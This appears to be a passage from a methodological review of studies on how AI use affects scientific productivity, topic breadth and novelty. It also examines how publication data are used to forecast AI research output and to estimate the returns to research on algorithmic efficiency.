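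A fixed effect for each author would compare a scientist's AI-using papers with the same person's other papers. This would remove lasting differences in talent and training, but not differences that change over time. If a scientist uses a large grant both to hire a machine learning specialist and to buy a better microscope, the later papers may get more citations because of the microscope. None of the paper-level estimates in the table includes author fixed effects.

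Adjusting for too many variables can also mislead. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI-using papers had 1.33 fewer members on average. If AI allows a smaller team to do the same work, and smaller teams get fewer citations, the resulting loss of citations is part of AI's effect. Comparing only teams of equal size would then hide that loss.

### What a causal study would need

Estimates of how language models affect scientists' productivity depend on the choice of comparison. Renault and colleagues showed that dating a scientist's adoption by their first flagged paper can create a false increase in output. In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that this happens but find that it explains only part of the observed increase.

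Kusumegi and colleagues first compared their detector with flagging papers at random at the same rate. The increase in output was 13% to 20% larger with the detector. They then identified adopters from papers written in 2023 and compared those authors' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% to 25%, while the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. Finally, they compared adopters with a group that included scientists who would adopt later, and the increase was 7%. They say that none of these estimates is causal, because scientists chose whether and when to adopt.

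The last of these tests points to a weakness in Hao and colleagues' matching. Their comparison group contains only scientists who never used AI, which excludes those who used it later. If each paper has a probability p of using AI, a formula from Renault and colleagues implies that this exclusion makes adopters look 1/(1 − p) times as productive. For p = 0.75%, the average in Hao and colleagues' data, the error is less than 1%. The error would explain the whole 10% gap in papers only if p were about 9%. The missing scientists therefore probably explain little of the gap, unless the matched scientists worked in areas where AI was much more common. Including later adopters in the comparison group would resolve this.

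The most convincing study would assign access to AI at random. Suppose a funder offers scientists the help of a machine learning engineer, but has too few engineers for all the applicants and holds a lottery. Five years later, 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers have used AI. The winners' papers average 12 citations and the losers' papers average 11. Winning raised AI use by 40 percentage points and citations by 1 per paper, so the estimated effect of using AI is 1/0.4, or 2.5 citations per paper. This estimate applies to scientists who used AI because they won, and it assumes that the engineers didn't affect citations in other ways.

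When access to AI isn't assigned by lottery, researchers can look for an event that changed access for reasons unrelated to the scientists. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) similarly used local AI policies to study Chinese companies. For scientists, the event might be the opening of a university computing cluster. The method fails if the event affects citations other than through access to AI, for example if the university also hires star researchers that year.

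Even a perfect lottery would measure AI's effect on citations rather than on the quality of research. An AI-using paper may get more citations because the number of papers on AI is growing. If 100 papers come out on a topic this year and 200 next year, and each later paper cites 10 of the earlier ones, the earlier papers average 20 citations. If the topic hadn't grown, they would average 10. To separate quality from popularity, the funder could also ask experts to rate the findings without telling them which methods were used.

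## Embedding measures of breadth, distance and concentration

Citations show how much attention a paper gets but little about its subject, so researchers use embeddings to study whether papers that use AI cover fewer subjects than other papers. Each paper's embedding is a point. The spread of a set of points indicates how varied the papers are, and the distance between two sets indicates how much their subjects differ.

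### Centres and spread

The centre, or centroid, of a group of embeddings is their average, taken one coordinate at a time. Suppose a group has four papers, with two numbers per embedding. The first coordinates are 1, 4, 4 and 7, which average 4, and the second coordinates also average 4, so the centre is at (4, 4). The paper at (1, 0) is 3 units to the left of the centre and 4 below it, so its distance from the centre is √(3² + 4²), or 5.

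| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | (1, 0), (4, 3), (4, 5), (7, 8) | (0, 4), (4, 0), (4, 8), (8, 4) |
| Centre | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Largest distance from the centre | 5 | 4 |
| Average distance from the centre | 3 | 4 |
| Average distance between two papers | 5.4 | 6.4 |

Group A is broader if breadth means the largest distance, but group B is broader on both averages. Two correct studies of the same papers could therefore reach different conclusions about which group is broader.

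Breadth and distance can also change separately. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) compared researchers who published papers alone after 2022 with those who published with co-authors. It measured breadth as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between an author's own papers. Breadth was 23% lower for the solo authors (0.089 versus 0.115), but both groups had moved about equally far from the centre of their earlier joint work.

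### Knowledge extent

Hao and colleagues measured breadth by the largest distance. They used SPECTER2 to give each paper an embedding of 768 numbers, and defined the knowledge extent (KE) of n papers as

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

KE = the largest of the distances ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the embedding of paper i, c is the centre and the bars stand for straight-line distance. They call the result a diameter, though it is closer to a radius.

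A larger set is more likely to include an unusual paper, and there are far fewer AI-using papers than others, so the team compared samples of equal size. They drew 1,000 papers of each kind from a discipline, calculated both knowledge extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI-using papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

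AI-using papers also had lower entropy, which measures how evenly papers are spread. If a field's papers divide equally among four topics, the entropy is 2 bits. If 70% are on one topic and 10% on each of the others, it is 1.36 bits. The entropy result matters because it depends on all the papers, whereas knowledge extent depends only on the most distant one.

The 4.63% figure describes very few papers. With samples of 1,000, the median of the largest distance is roughly the distance that one paper in 1,400 exceeds, since 0.9993 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.5. With samples of 100, it would be the distance that one paper in 145 exceeds, and the gap might be larger or smaller.

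The abstract goes further and says that AI adoption shrinks the collective volume of topics studied. But the analysis compares two groups of papers, so it can't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Suppose chemists publish 1,000 papers on many topics and then add ten AI-using papers on one topic. The ten cover fewer topics than the thousand, but chemistry still covers everything it did before. It would narrow only if the AI-using papers replaced work on other topics. The 4.63% reduction is also in a length, not a volume. Shrinking a circle's radius by that much reduces its area by about 9%, and the reduction grows with each added dimension.

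The age of the papers could also distort the comparison, because most AI-using papers are recent, while the others are spread over 45 years, during which research topics changed a great deal. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only papers from 2023 onwards, so age probably doesn't explain all of it.

They think the narrowing happens mainly because scientists use AI where data are plentiful. Across topics, the correlation between the share of AI-using papers and the abundance of data rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. They estimated abundance from how often titles and abstracts contain words such as "data" and "dataset". AI-using papers tend to contain these words anyway, which may account for part of the correlation. When they divided topics into ten tiers by data abundance, AI-using papers still had a smaller knowledge extent in every tier, so data abundance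 can't be the whole explanation.

### Research that follows an AI-using paper

Hao and colleagues found that the distance between a paper and the papers that cite it was 3.46% larger for papers that used AI. The narrowing therefore doesn't seem to come from the work that individual papers inspire.

They then looked at whether the citing papers cite each other. If n papers cite the same work, and there are k citations among them, then

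follow-on engagement = k / (n(n − 1)/2)

If ten papers cite the same paper, they could have 45 citations among them, so if they have 9, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI-using papers than for others. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's results.

Popularity alone could explain this. Suppose each citing paper cites two of the others on average. With 11 citing papers, there are 22 citations out of a possible 55, or 40%. With 21 citing papers, there are 42 out of 210, or 20%. Nearly doubling the number of citing papers halves the measured engagement, even though each paper still cites two others on average. AI-using papers get about twice as many citations a year as other papers, and the formula doesn't adjust for that.

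Hao and colleagues also compared 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. Pairs in which neither paper cited the other were typically 18% further apart than pairs linked by a citation, as expected, since SPECTER was trained to place linked papers close together. But the closest unlinked pairs were 77% closer than the closest linked pairs. They take this as a sign that researchers unknowingly duplicate each other's work.

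A simpler explanation is that the data contain about ten times as many unlinked pairs as linked ones, so the unlinked pairs are more likely to include an extremely close one. Another is that some unlinked pairs may be two records of the same paper, which would cite the same works and have nearly identical embeddings but not cite each other. OpenAlex had millions of such duplicates until November 2026.

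### Distance from the rest of the field

Duede and colleagues identified AI papers by keyword and used about 80 million papers from 20 fields to examine whether the AI papers have spread through each field's journals and whether they resemble the field's other papers.

For the first question, they calculated the share of AI papers in each journal or conference and measured how unequal these shares were:

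G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

ubiquity = 1 − G

Here G is the Gini coefficient, n is the number of venues, and x₁ to xₙ are their AI shares from lowest to highest. If four journals have AI shares of 0%, 0%, 10% and 30%, G is (10 + 3 × 30) / (4 × 40), or 0.625, and ubiquity is 0.375. If all four have a share of 10%, ubiquity is 1.

Ubiquity has risen quickly in every field over the last decade, which shows that AI papers now appear in a larger share of journals. But growth in the number of AI papers would raise ubiquity even if editors had not become more open to them. Suppose a field has 100 journals. Ten AI papers can appear in at most ten of them, so ubiquity can't exceed 0.1. With 100 AI papers, it could reach 1.

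For the second question, the team calculated two centres for each field each year, one for its AI papers and one for its remaining papers. They used cosine similarity to compare these centres with each other and with the centre of computer science's AI papers. The percentages below are changes in similarity since 1985 for seven of the fields.

| Field | AI papers and computer science's AI papers | Other papers and computer science's AI papers | AI papers and other papers in the field |
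|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and food sciences | +57.9% | +16.0% | −4.0% |
| Materials science | +42.9% | +5.0% | −9.6% |
| Environmental science | +42.7% | +9.6% | −12.7% |
| Medicine | +37.4% | +25.3% | −6.2% |
| Psychology | +3.7% | +2.1% | +0.6% |
| Linguistics | −9.2% | −9.2% | +1.7% |
| Philosophy | −18.5% | −9.9% | +3.1% |

AI papers moved towards computer science in 14 of the 19 other fields, and away from the rest of their own field in 16 of the 20. Philosophy is an understandable exception, because a philosopher's essay on machine consciousness counts as an AI paper here but has more in common with other philosophy than with computer science. Duede and colleagues compare AI papers and other papers to oil and water, because they appear in the same journals but don't mix. This overstates the separation a little, since the average similarity between the two groups within a field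 was still 0.94.

Part of the movement towards computer science may come from having more papers to average. In 1985 many fields had few AI papers, so their centres were partly noise. Suppose two groups have the same true centre, and each paper is as far from it as it is from the origin. The centre of five papers from one group would have a similarity of about 0.91 with the true centre, while the centre of 5,000 papers would have a similarity of nearly 1. The groups would appear to converge as they gained papers, even if their subjects never changed. This effect would also make AI papers look more like the rest of their field over time, but Duede and colleagues found the opposite, so the separation within fields is better supported than the movement towards computer science.

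They also report that ubiquity rises as a field's AI papers become less like its other papers. Their regression has a fixed effect for each field but none for each year, so any two quantities that both changed steadily between 1985 and 2022 could appear related. The link they report may only reflect that both measures changed over time.

### Concentration within computer science

Hao and colleagues left computer science out, and it is the field where one would most expect AI to crowd out other subjects. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. (This is a different team from the Lu et al. who built a classifier for Web of Science papers, but it shares an author, James Evans, with Hao and colleagues.)

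The team used counts of words and citations instead of embeddings. They scored each word in an abstract by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in that abstract but rare in others, and kept the ten highest-scoring words. For each year, they counted how many papers had each word in their top ten and calculated the Gini coefficient of the counts. A higher coefficient means more papers share the same few keywords.

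The Gini coefficient for keywords stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. The coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. The keyword result also held when the team kept five or fifteen words per abstract. The number of words kept affects the level of the coefficient, so the rise is more meaningful than the exact values.

Growth in the number of papers might also raise the keyword Gini, but it is unlikely to explain the rise after 2017, because the coefficient was flat between 1990 and 2017 while computer science grew enormously. Growth could raise the coefficient because most distinctive words in a small collection appear once, so the counts are nearly equal, while some words in a large collection appear thousands of times.

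Lu and colleagues attribute the change to the transformer. The timing is slightly too early for that, because the transformer paper came out in 2017, after most other papers from that year had been written. But the graph shows a three-year rolling average, which could make a break in 2018 or 2019 appear to start sooner.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also finds a decline in the variety of computer science topics, but its timing differs from the other study's. The decline is almost linear, began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. The study measures variety with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares how often different terms appear in two papers. Variety hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In the health and life sciences, it was already falling before 2022 and fell faster afterwards.

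Researchers have also moved between subjects. Lu and colleagues sorted authors into AI, systems and theory by the papers they published each year, and found that 53.8% of 918,862 switches were into AI. This figure alone is weak evidence of a shift towards AI, because equal flows in and out would give 50% if nearly every switch involved AI. Better evidence is that more people moved into AI than out of it every year, and that AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025.

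The team claims more broadly that each breakthrough uses up the ideas it makes possible. They treated each noun as an idea and called it new the first time it appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet (a 2012 neural network for recognizing images) and again after the transformer, and fell after each jump. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy and AlphaFold, two advances in determining the shapes of proteins. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Attention" was an ordinary English word long before it named the central mechanism of the transformer, so this method could miss one of the most important ideas in the data. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that too few years have passed since 2022 to say whether the cycle is repeating with large language models.

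### Research ideas from AI agents

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used AI agents to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, with five ways of prompting or organising the agents and five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and the prompts asked for novel ideas.

| | AI-generated ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance between items in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
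| Cosine distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI-generated ideas were narrower than human papers in all of the 12 fields except mathematics, and a measure based on distance from the centre gave the same overall result. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, but 90.4% had a new method. Agents that could search the literature produced ideas further from the starting papers than a model given a single prompt did.

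The study's design explains some of the gap. The agents produced an average of about 19 ideas from each set of five starting papers, and ideas from the same set naturally resemble each other. The agents also had to base their ideas on all five papers, whereas the distance comparison uses later human papers that cite at least one of them. Authors often cite a paper for something minor, so a medical paper might cite a statistics paper for one formula and lie very far from it.

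The study also can't show how current agents behave, because four of its five models were open ones with 8 to 35 billion parameters and the fifth, GPT-5.4, is well behind today's best. Greater capability didn't obviously make ideas more varied, though, as GPT-5.4's were the least varied of all, at 0.518.

### Do the distances reflect topics?

SPECTER was trained on citations, so the distances between its embeddings may partly reflect citing habits. Biologists and geologists who use the same neural network often cite the same AI papers. SPECTER may therefore place texts that mention such networks close together, even when one is about cells and the other about earthquakes. Papers that use AI would then look less varied than the scientific questions they address.

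The way Hao and colleagues selected the papers could have a similar effect. Their classifier picked papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those in AI venues, and any group chosen for its resemblance to something will tend to be compact. One could test this by training a classifier to find papers that use another widespread method, such as mass spectrometry, and checking whether those papers also have a smaller knowledge extent.

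To check their results, Hao and colleagues replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance, reduced the 768 dimensions to the 135 that account for 90% of the variation, and repeated the analysis on papers that are also in Web of Science. The pattern held each time. But all these checks use SPECTER2's embeddings, so they can't reveal errors in those embeddings. Repeating the analysis with a model that learned only from text would be more informative.

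Castro-Torres and colleagues provide some support, using topic labels instead of distances. AI-using papers had lower entropy across topics, while papers that reported other methods were about as varied as papers that reported none. This makes it less likely that any group of papers that share a method would look narrow, although "other methods" covers a wide range. Group size may also matter, because if a field has only ten AI-using papers, the five most common topics must contain at least half of them.

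### Invalid abstracts and changes in wording

The quality of an embedding depends on the text it is computed from. Kim and colleagues sorted the invalid abstracts they found in OpenAlex into seven types. The most common type (29%) had too little content, often just the conclusion. Others contained repository metadata (15%), another section of the paper (14%), text from a web page (12%), an abstract that was cut off (12%), a placeholder (9%) or a different kind of document, such as a correction (8%). Their overall rate of invalid abstracts, 12%, depends on how strictly one defines "invalid". Before the two human annotators discussed the difficult cases, one had rejected 7% of abstracts and the other 23%.

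Knowledge extent is especially vulnerable to such errors. Suppose 999 papers are an average distance of 8 from the centre, and the furthest is at 10. If the thousandth has a cookie notice in place of its abstract and is 15 from the centre, knowledge extent rises from 10 to 15, while the average distance rises only from 8 to 8.007. Errors can also make papers look too similar, as when thousands of chemistry records have the same placeholder text.

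The errors probably don't affect AI and non-AI papers equally. A classifier that reads abstracts is unlikely to label a cookie notice as AI, so most invalid abstracts should end up among the non-AI papers and make them look more varied. Older papers, few of which use AI, also have more invalid abstracts. This could produce a gap like the one Hao and colleagues found, even if the two groups covered equally varied topics. Their results for papers from 2023 onwards are more reassuring, but at the 6.5% rate Kim and colleagues report for recent papers, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain about 65 invalid abstracts. Removing the invalid abstracts and recalculating would show whether they explain the gap.

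Language also affects the distances. On Matsui's map of SPECTER2 embeddings, two of the labelled regions consisted of papers that shared a language (Turkish or Indonesian) rather than a topic. Matsui therefore used only English papers to measure changes in subject.

Even among English papers, similar wording can be mistaken for similar research. *More of the same?* (2026) finds that a growing share of papers contain passages close in meaning to recent work, with the largest increase as scientists took up language models, but it cautions that the measure captures language rather than the novelty of ideas. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares abstracts by where the first author works. Abstracts from countries where English isn't the dominant language were once more distinctive, but after 2022 they lost more of that distinctiveness than the others.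 This may be because these authors now use chatbots to polish their English, though the study has no data on who used one. If so, the embeddings would move closer together without the research becoming less varied.

### When narrowing is harmful

Even a real narrowing might be good for science. When a new virus appears, it makes sense for thousands of biologists to study it at once, which will put their papers close together. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help with replication and practical solutions. They also found almost no correlation between a subfield's knowledge extent and how often its papers are cited or how disruptive they are. They conclude that variety does no harm, though it also has no benefit on these measures.

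Lu and colleagues reply that the danger lies in the future, because the next breakthrough may need ideas that the current one has pushed aside, as neural networks once were. This is plausible but hard to test with only three breakthroughs in their data.

Individual AI-using papers also appear to be unusually novel. Ding and colleagues found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth for citing unusual combinations of journals, and 5.0 points more likely to introduce new terms. This is compatible with a narrower field, because if a hundred teams each combine radiology with computer vision, every paper crosses a boundary between disciplines but all hundred combine the same two.

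The effect may also depend on how capable AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel questions only when AI is capable enough. Most of the AI-using papers in these studies relied on much weaker systems than today's, so even if the findings are right about the past, they could be a poor guide to the next few years.

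Measuring novelty directly would help to settle this. *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* (Demes, 2026) describes a British competition that tested automatic measures of novelty against the ratings of experts who had the full papers. The winning method, from Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, uses a language model to read a paper and some of the works it cites, weigh the arguments for and against its novelty, and give a score from 0 to 100 with written reasons. So far, the method has been validated only on journal articles. The same kind of test would work for knowledge extent. Experts could read pairs of small collections of papers and say which covers a wider range of knowledge, and researchers could check how often the embedding measure ranks them the same way.

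## Using publication data to forecast AI progress

Forecasters use publication data to predict how many AI papers will appear and which topics they will cover. Economists also use it to estimate how much research it takes to make AI algorithms more efficient. Forecasts of paper counts are the easiest to check, because arXiv publishes its totals.

### Forecasting the number of papers

The forecasting site Metaculus (2019) asked its users how many AI papers would appear on arXiv that year. The median forecast was 27,360 and the outcome about 27,050, an error of 1%. It also asked what share of those papers would be about language. The median forecast was 16.0% and the outcome 15.2%. Both questions opened in August, when forecasters already had seven months of data.

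The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) asked a similar question about July to September 2020 and closed it the day after the quarter ended. The mean forecast was 10,793 papers, and the actual count was 10,808. Forecasters did much worse when they had to commit before the period began. On a RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) question about the second half of 2021, they gave a 63% chance to more than 30,000 papers and a 1% chance to fewer than 26,000. The actual count was below 26,000.

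Forecasters seem to have assumed that the old trend in AI publications would continue. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the monthly number of AI papers on arXiv was doubling about every 23 months, or growing by 44% a year. If the fourth quarter of 2020 was like the third, that rate would have given about 31,000 papers in the second half of 2021, in the middle of the range that the forecasters thought most likely. Actual growth was at most about 20%.

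The same thing happened in a larger Metaculus tournament funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The table shows how far the median forecasts of the number of arXiv papers, all made by April 2021, were above the outcome.

| Subject | Six months to June 2021 | Year to January 2022 | Two years to February 2023 |
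|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| Computer vision | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Few-shot learning | 0% | 10% | 9% |
| AI safety and interpretability | −1% | 3% | 18% |

The median forecast in Metaculus (2021) for language papers in the year to January 2022 was about 9,600, and the actual number was about 8,100. The errors in the table aren't independent, because the periods overlap and growth slowed across several subjects at once. They are therefore better evidence of one surprise than of a lasting tendency to forecast too many papers.

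The opposite error looks likely over a longer period. A 2021 Metaculus question on how many language papers will appear on arXiv between January 2021 and January 2030 has a median forecast of 110,000. Contaldi counted 2,880 papers in arXiv's language category in September 2026. If that pace holds, the last three years of the period will add about 104,000 papers. The 17,000 papers from the two years to February 2023 would bring the total to about 121,000, even without counting the years in between.

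Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* covers a narrower subject from 2021 to 2026. The median forecast is 7,063 e-prints, and the question will have an answer soon.

### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

Krenn and colleagues also tried to predict the content of future research. Their method, which appeared in a journal as *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction* (2023), treats the literature as a network of concepts:

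1. Collect 143,000 papers from four AI-related arXiv categories, dating from 1992 to 2020, and extract phrases from their titles and abstracts. After cleaning, this gave 64,719 concepts, such as "decision tree".
2. Link two concepts if they appear together in a title or abstract, and record the date. This gave about 18 million linked pairs.
3. Go back one, three or five years from 2021 and choose 10 million pairs that had no link at the time.
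4. Rank these pairs by how likely they are to have a link by 2021. Most models used features such as how many links each concept had and how many neighbours the two shared.
5. Compare the ranking with the links that actually formed.

The accuracy measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Suppose two pairs became linked, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three didn't, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Comparing each linked pair with each unlinked pair makes six comparisons. The 0.9 is higher than all three unlinked scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

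The best models reached an AUC of 0.93 for new links, and above 0.995 for pairs that at least three papers later combined. Even with scores this high, most of the pairs a model flags can be wrong, because only 1% to 3% of all pairs became linked. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million pairs become linked. A model with an AUC of about 0.93 might find 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It would flag 80,000 correct pairs and 990,000 wrong ones, so its precision would be about 7%.

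Much of the accuracy also comes from the concepts' popularity. A formula that added the two concepts' link counts did better than some of the trained models. Predicting that researchers will combine "neural network" with something new is fairly safe, but it gives little information about where the field is going.

The test was also easier than real forecasting because Krenn and colleagues took their list of concepts from papers up to 2020. Even a model predicting from 2016 had a list of the terms that would matter later, while a real forecaster in 2016 couldn't have included terms that nobody had coined yet. Krenn and colleagues say predicting new concepts is a harder problem and leave it for later work.

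A link between two concepts may also turn out to be unimportant. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) therefore tried to predict citations. They used 21 million papers to build a network of 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, and added up the citations of all papers that linked each pair. A neural network then used 141 features of each unlinked pair to predict whether it would receive a given number of citations within three years.

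The AUC was above 0.9 in most tests. But a pair of concepts can't collect citations until a paper links them, and most pairs are never linked, so the average over 10 million pairs was 0.029 citations. The model could do well just by predicting which pairs would become linked. Gu and Krenn checked this by testing how well the model separated linked pairs with at least 100 citations from linked pairs with five or fewer. The AUC fell to about 0.67, even though leaving out the pairs in the middle made the task easier. The model's top-ranked pair for the years after 2022 was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very risky bet.

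### Predicting topics and citations

A simpler method is to look for recent papers that are being cited unusually fast. Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) scored arXiv papers from June 2017 to December 2018 by taking each paper's citation count, subtracting the average for papers posted within ten days of it, and dividing by the standard deviation. At the end of 2018, the BERT paper, one of the most important in the field, was less than three months old and had only 20 citations. It scored 12.0, slightly more than an older paper with 261 citations.

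Interpreting the list was harder. Eger and colleagues sorted the top papers by subject and correctly predicted that text generation would lead language research. They also speculated that work on representing text as vectors would decline, but they had put BERT in that category, and researchers later built many models for this purpose on BERT, including SPECTER. In machine learning, they expected reinforcement learning and adversarial methods (ways of fooling neural networks, or of training them against each other) to remain the leading topics.

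Reinforcement learning did keep growing. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) studied 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, and found that reinforcement learning was the largest topic until large language models overtook it in 2024. Reinforcement learning grew smoothly, whereas language models and diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise) were marginal for years and then surged.

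Khanbayov and Kurban looked for signs that a topic was about to surge. They set four criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on surges between 2023 and 2025. The criteria caught 63% of the topics that surged (recall), and 27% of the topics they flagged went on to surge (precision), twice the rate of about 13.5% for all topics. For 2026 to 2028 the criteria flag AI agents, reasoning, multimodal language models, retrieval-augmented generation (which lets a model look up documents) and world models. Several of these were already prominent in 2025, so their continued growth would be only weak evidence that the criteria work.

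A topic's share of papers is hard to forecast even one year ahead. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted 98,000 arXiv papers on AI and related subjects into 202 topics and tried to predict how each topic's share would change between the year to September 2024 and the year to September 2025. The best method, based on the citation records of each topic's authors, explained 17% of the variation, compared with 15% for a straight-line extrapolation. These methods were simple baselines, and better ones may exist.

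Ajith and colleagues also predicted how many citations each paper would get in its first year. Embeddings of the title and abstract gave a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true counts. Adding embeddings of the paper's main references and the authors' earlier work, along with citation data, raised this to 0.51. An AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing its own method reached 0.53. Its predictions were still off by an average of 4.3 citations, and the average paper had fewer than six.

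Higher figures often come from easier questions. *MIRAI* (2026) cites earlier work that used embeddings of titles and abstracts to predict, with 80% accuracy, whether a paper's citation count would be above or below a cut-off. If the cut-off were the top 20%, a model that always predicted "below" would also be right 80% of the time.

Language models seem to need information about trends, as well as a paper's text, to predict its impact. *FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that leading language models couldn't reliably tell future high-impact papers from ordinary ones. A model that tracked how topics moved through embedding space did better on 3,200 arXiv papers, and the language models improved when they were given that model's results.

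Forecasts of whole research ideas are harder to score, because a vague idea is more likely to match a later paper. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had language models read a summary of recent papers on a topic and propose five ideas. Another model then checked whether papers from the next few months matched them. At least one idea matched in 76% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Qwen's ideas were broader, which may explain some of its lead. Both models are old, but forecasts from newer ones will have the same scoring problem.

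*PreScience* uses a stricter test that gives a model the main references of a real future paper and asks it to predict the title and abstract. GPT-5's predictions averaged 5.6 on a ten-point scale of similarity to the real paper, while submitting one of the references as the prediction scored 4.3.

All of these methods work best for topics that are already growing. They are least useful for the breakthroughs that matter most for AI progress. Lu and colleagues point out that neither publication data nor peer review can reliably identify these breakthroughs in advance.

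### Papers as a measure of research effort

Other forecasts start from research effort. Their output is usually algorithmic efficiency: if a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. A common model is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, and β for ideas becoming harder to find. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast:

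λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. With returns of 2, doubling research effort eventually makes algorithms four times as efficient. Forecasters care especially whether returns are above 1. If AI systems did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled the amount they could do, progress would speed up with returns above 1 and slow down below 1.

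*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose efficiency triples every year, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. If research effort doubles every eight years, its growth rate is ln 2 / 8, or 0.087, and returns are 1.10/0.087, or about 13. If effort doubles every 23 months, its growth rate is 0.36 and returns are about 3.

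The rate of efficiency growth is uncertain too. The table shows the returns implied by four series of paper counts if efficiency doubles, triples or grows tenfold each year.

| Papers used as research effort | Annual growth | Efficiency doubles | Efficiency triples | Efficiency grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 | 13.0 | 27.3 |
| arXiv machine learning category, 2022–2025 | 17.7% | 4.3 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
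| Five AI conferences, 2017–2025 | 29.9% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Krenn and colleagues' arXiv categories, up to 2020 | 43.6% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.4 |

The estimates are all above 1, but they range from 1.9 to 27.3, and the choice of paper count alone changes the result more than fourfold. All of them are probably too high, because paper counts don't capture growth in the computing power researchers use.

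*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead measures effort as a weighted average of the growth in researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that help with research. The weights are their shares of spending. Suppose researchers account for 40% of spending and grow by 35% a year, experimental compute accounts for 50% and triples, and compute for AI assistance accounts for 10% and quadruples:

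growth of effort = 0.4 × ln 1.35 + 0.5 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.81

If efficiency triples, returns are 1.10/0.81, or about 1.4. Counting only the researchers would give 3.7.

Even with good data, dividing one growth rate by another is a rough method. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the result can differ from more rigorous estimates by a factor of three or more. The paper's 90% intervals are 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.5 to 3.7 for the efficiency with which reinforcement learning uses its training data, so both include 1. Computer chess, which has the best data, gave a central estimate of 0.83. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that progress is measured this often for few other kinds of software.

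Some researchers use papers less directly. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used machine learning to estimate the skills of deep learning researchers from their arXiv papers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counted people in occupations related to AI research and used the annual number of papers only as a common scale for its data series.

### Research that never becomes a paper

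Companies release nearly all notable AI models but write only a small share of AI papers. They have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, so they leave much of the research behind those models unpublished.

Unpublished research distorts the estimated returns only when the published share changes. If papers always represented 30% of research, their number would grow at the same rate as research. But suppose research effort quadruples in eight years while the published share falls from 60% to 30%. The number of papers only doubles, so an analyst who uses it to measure effort will estimate returns twice as high as they should be.

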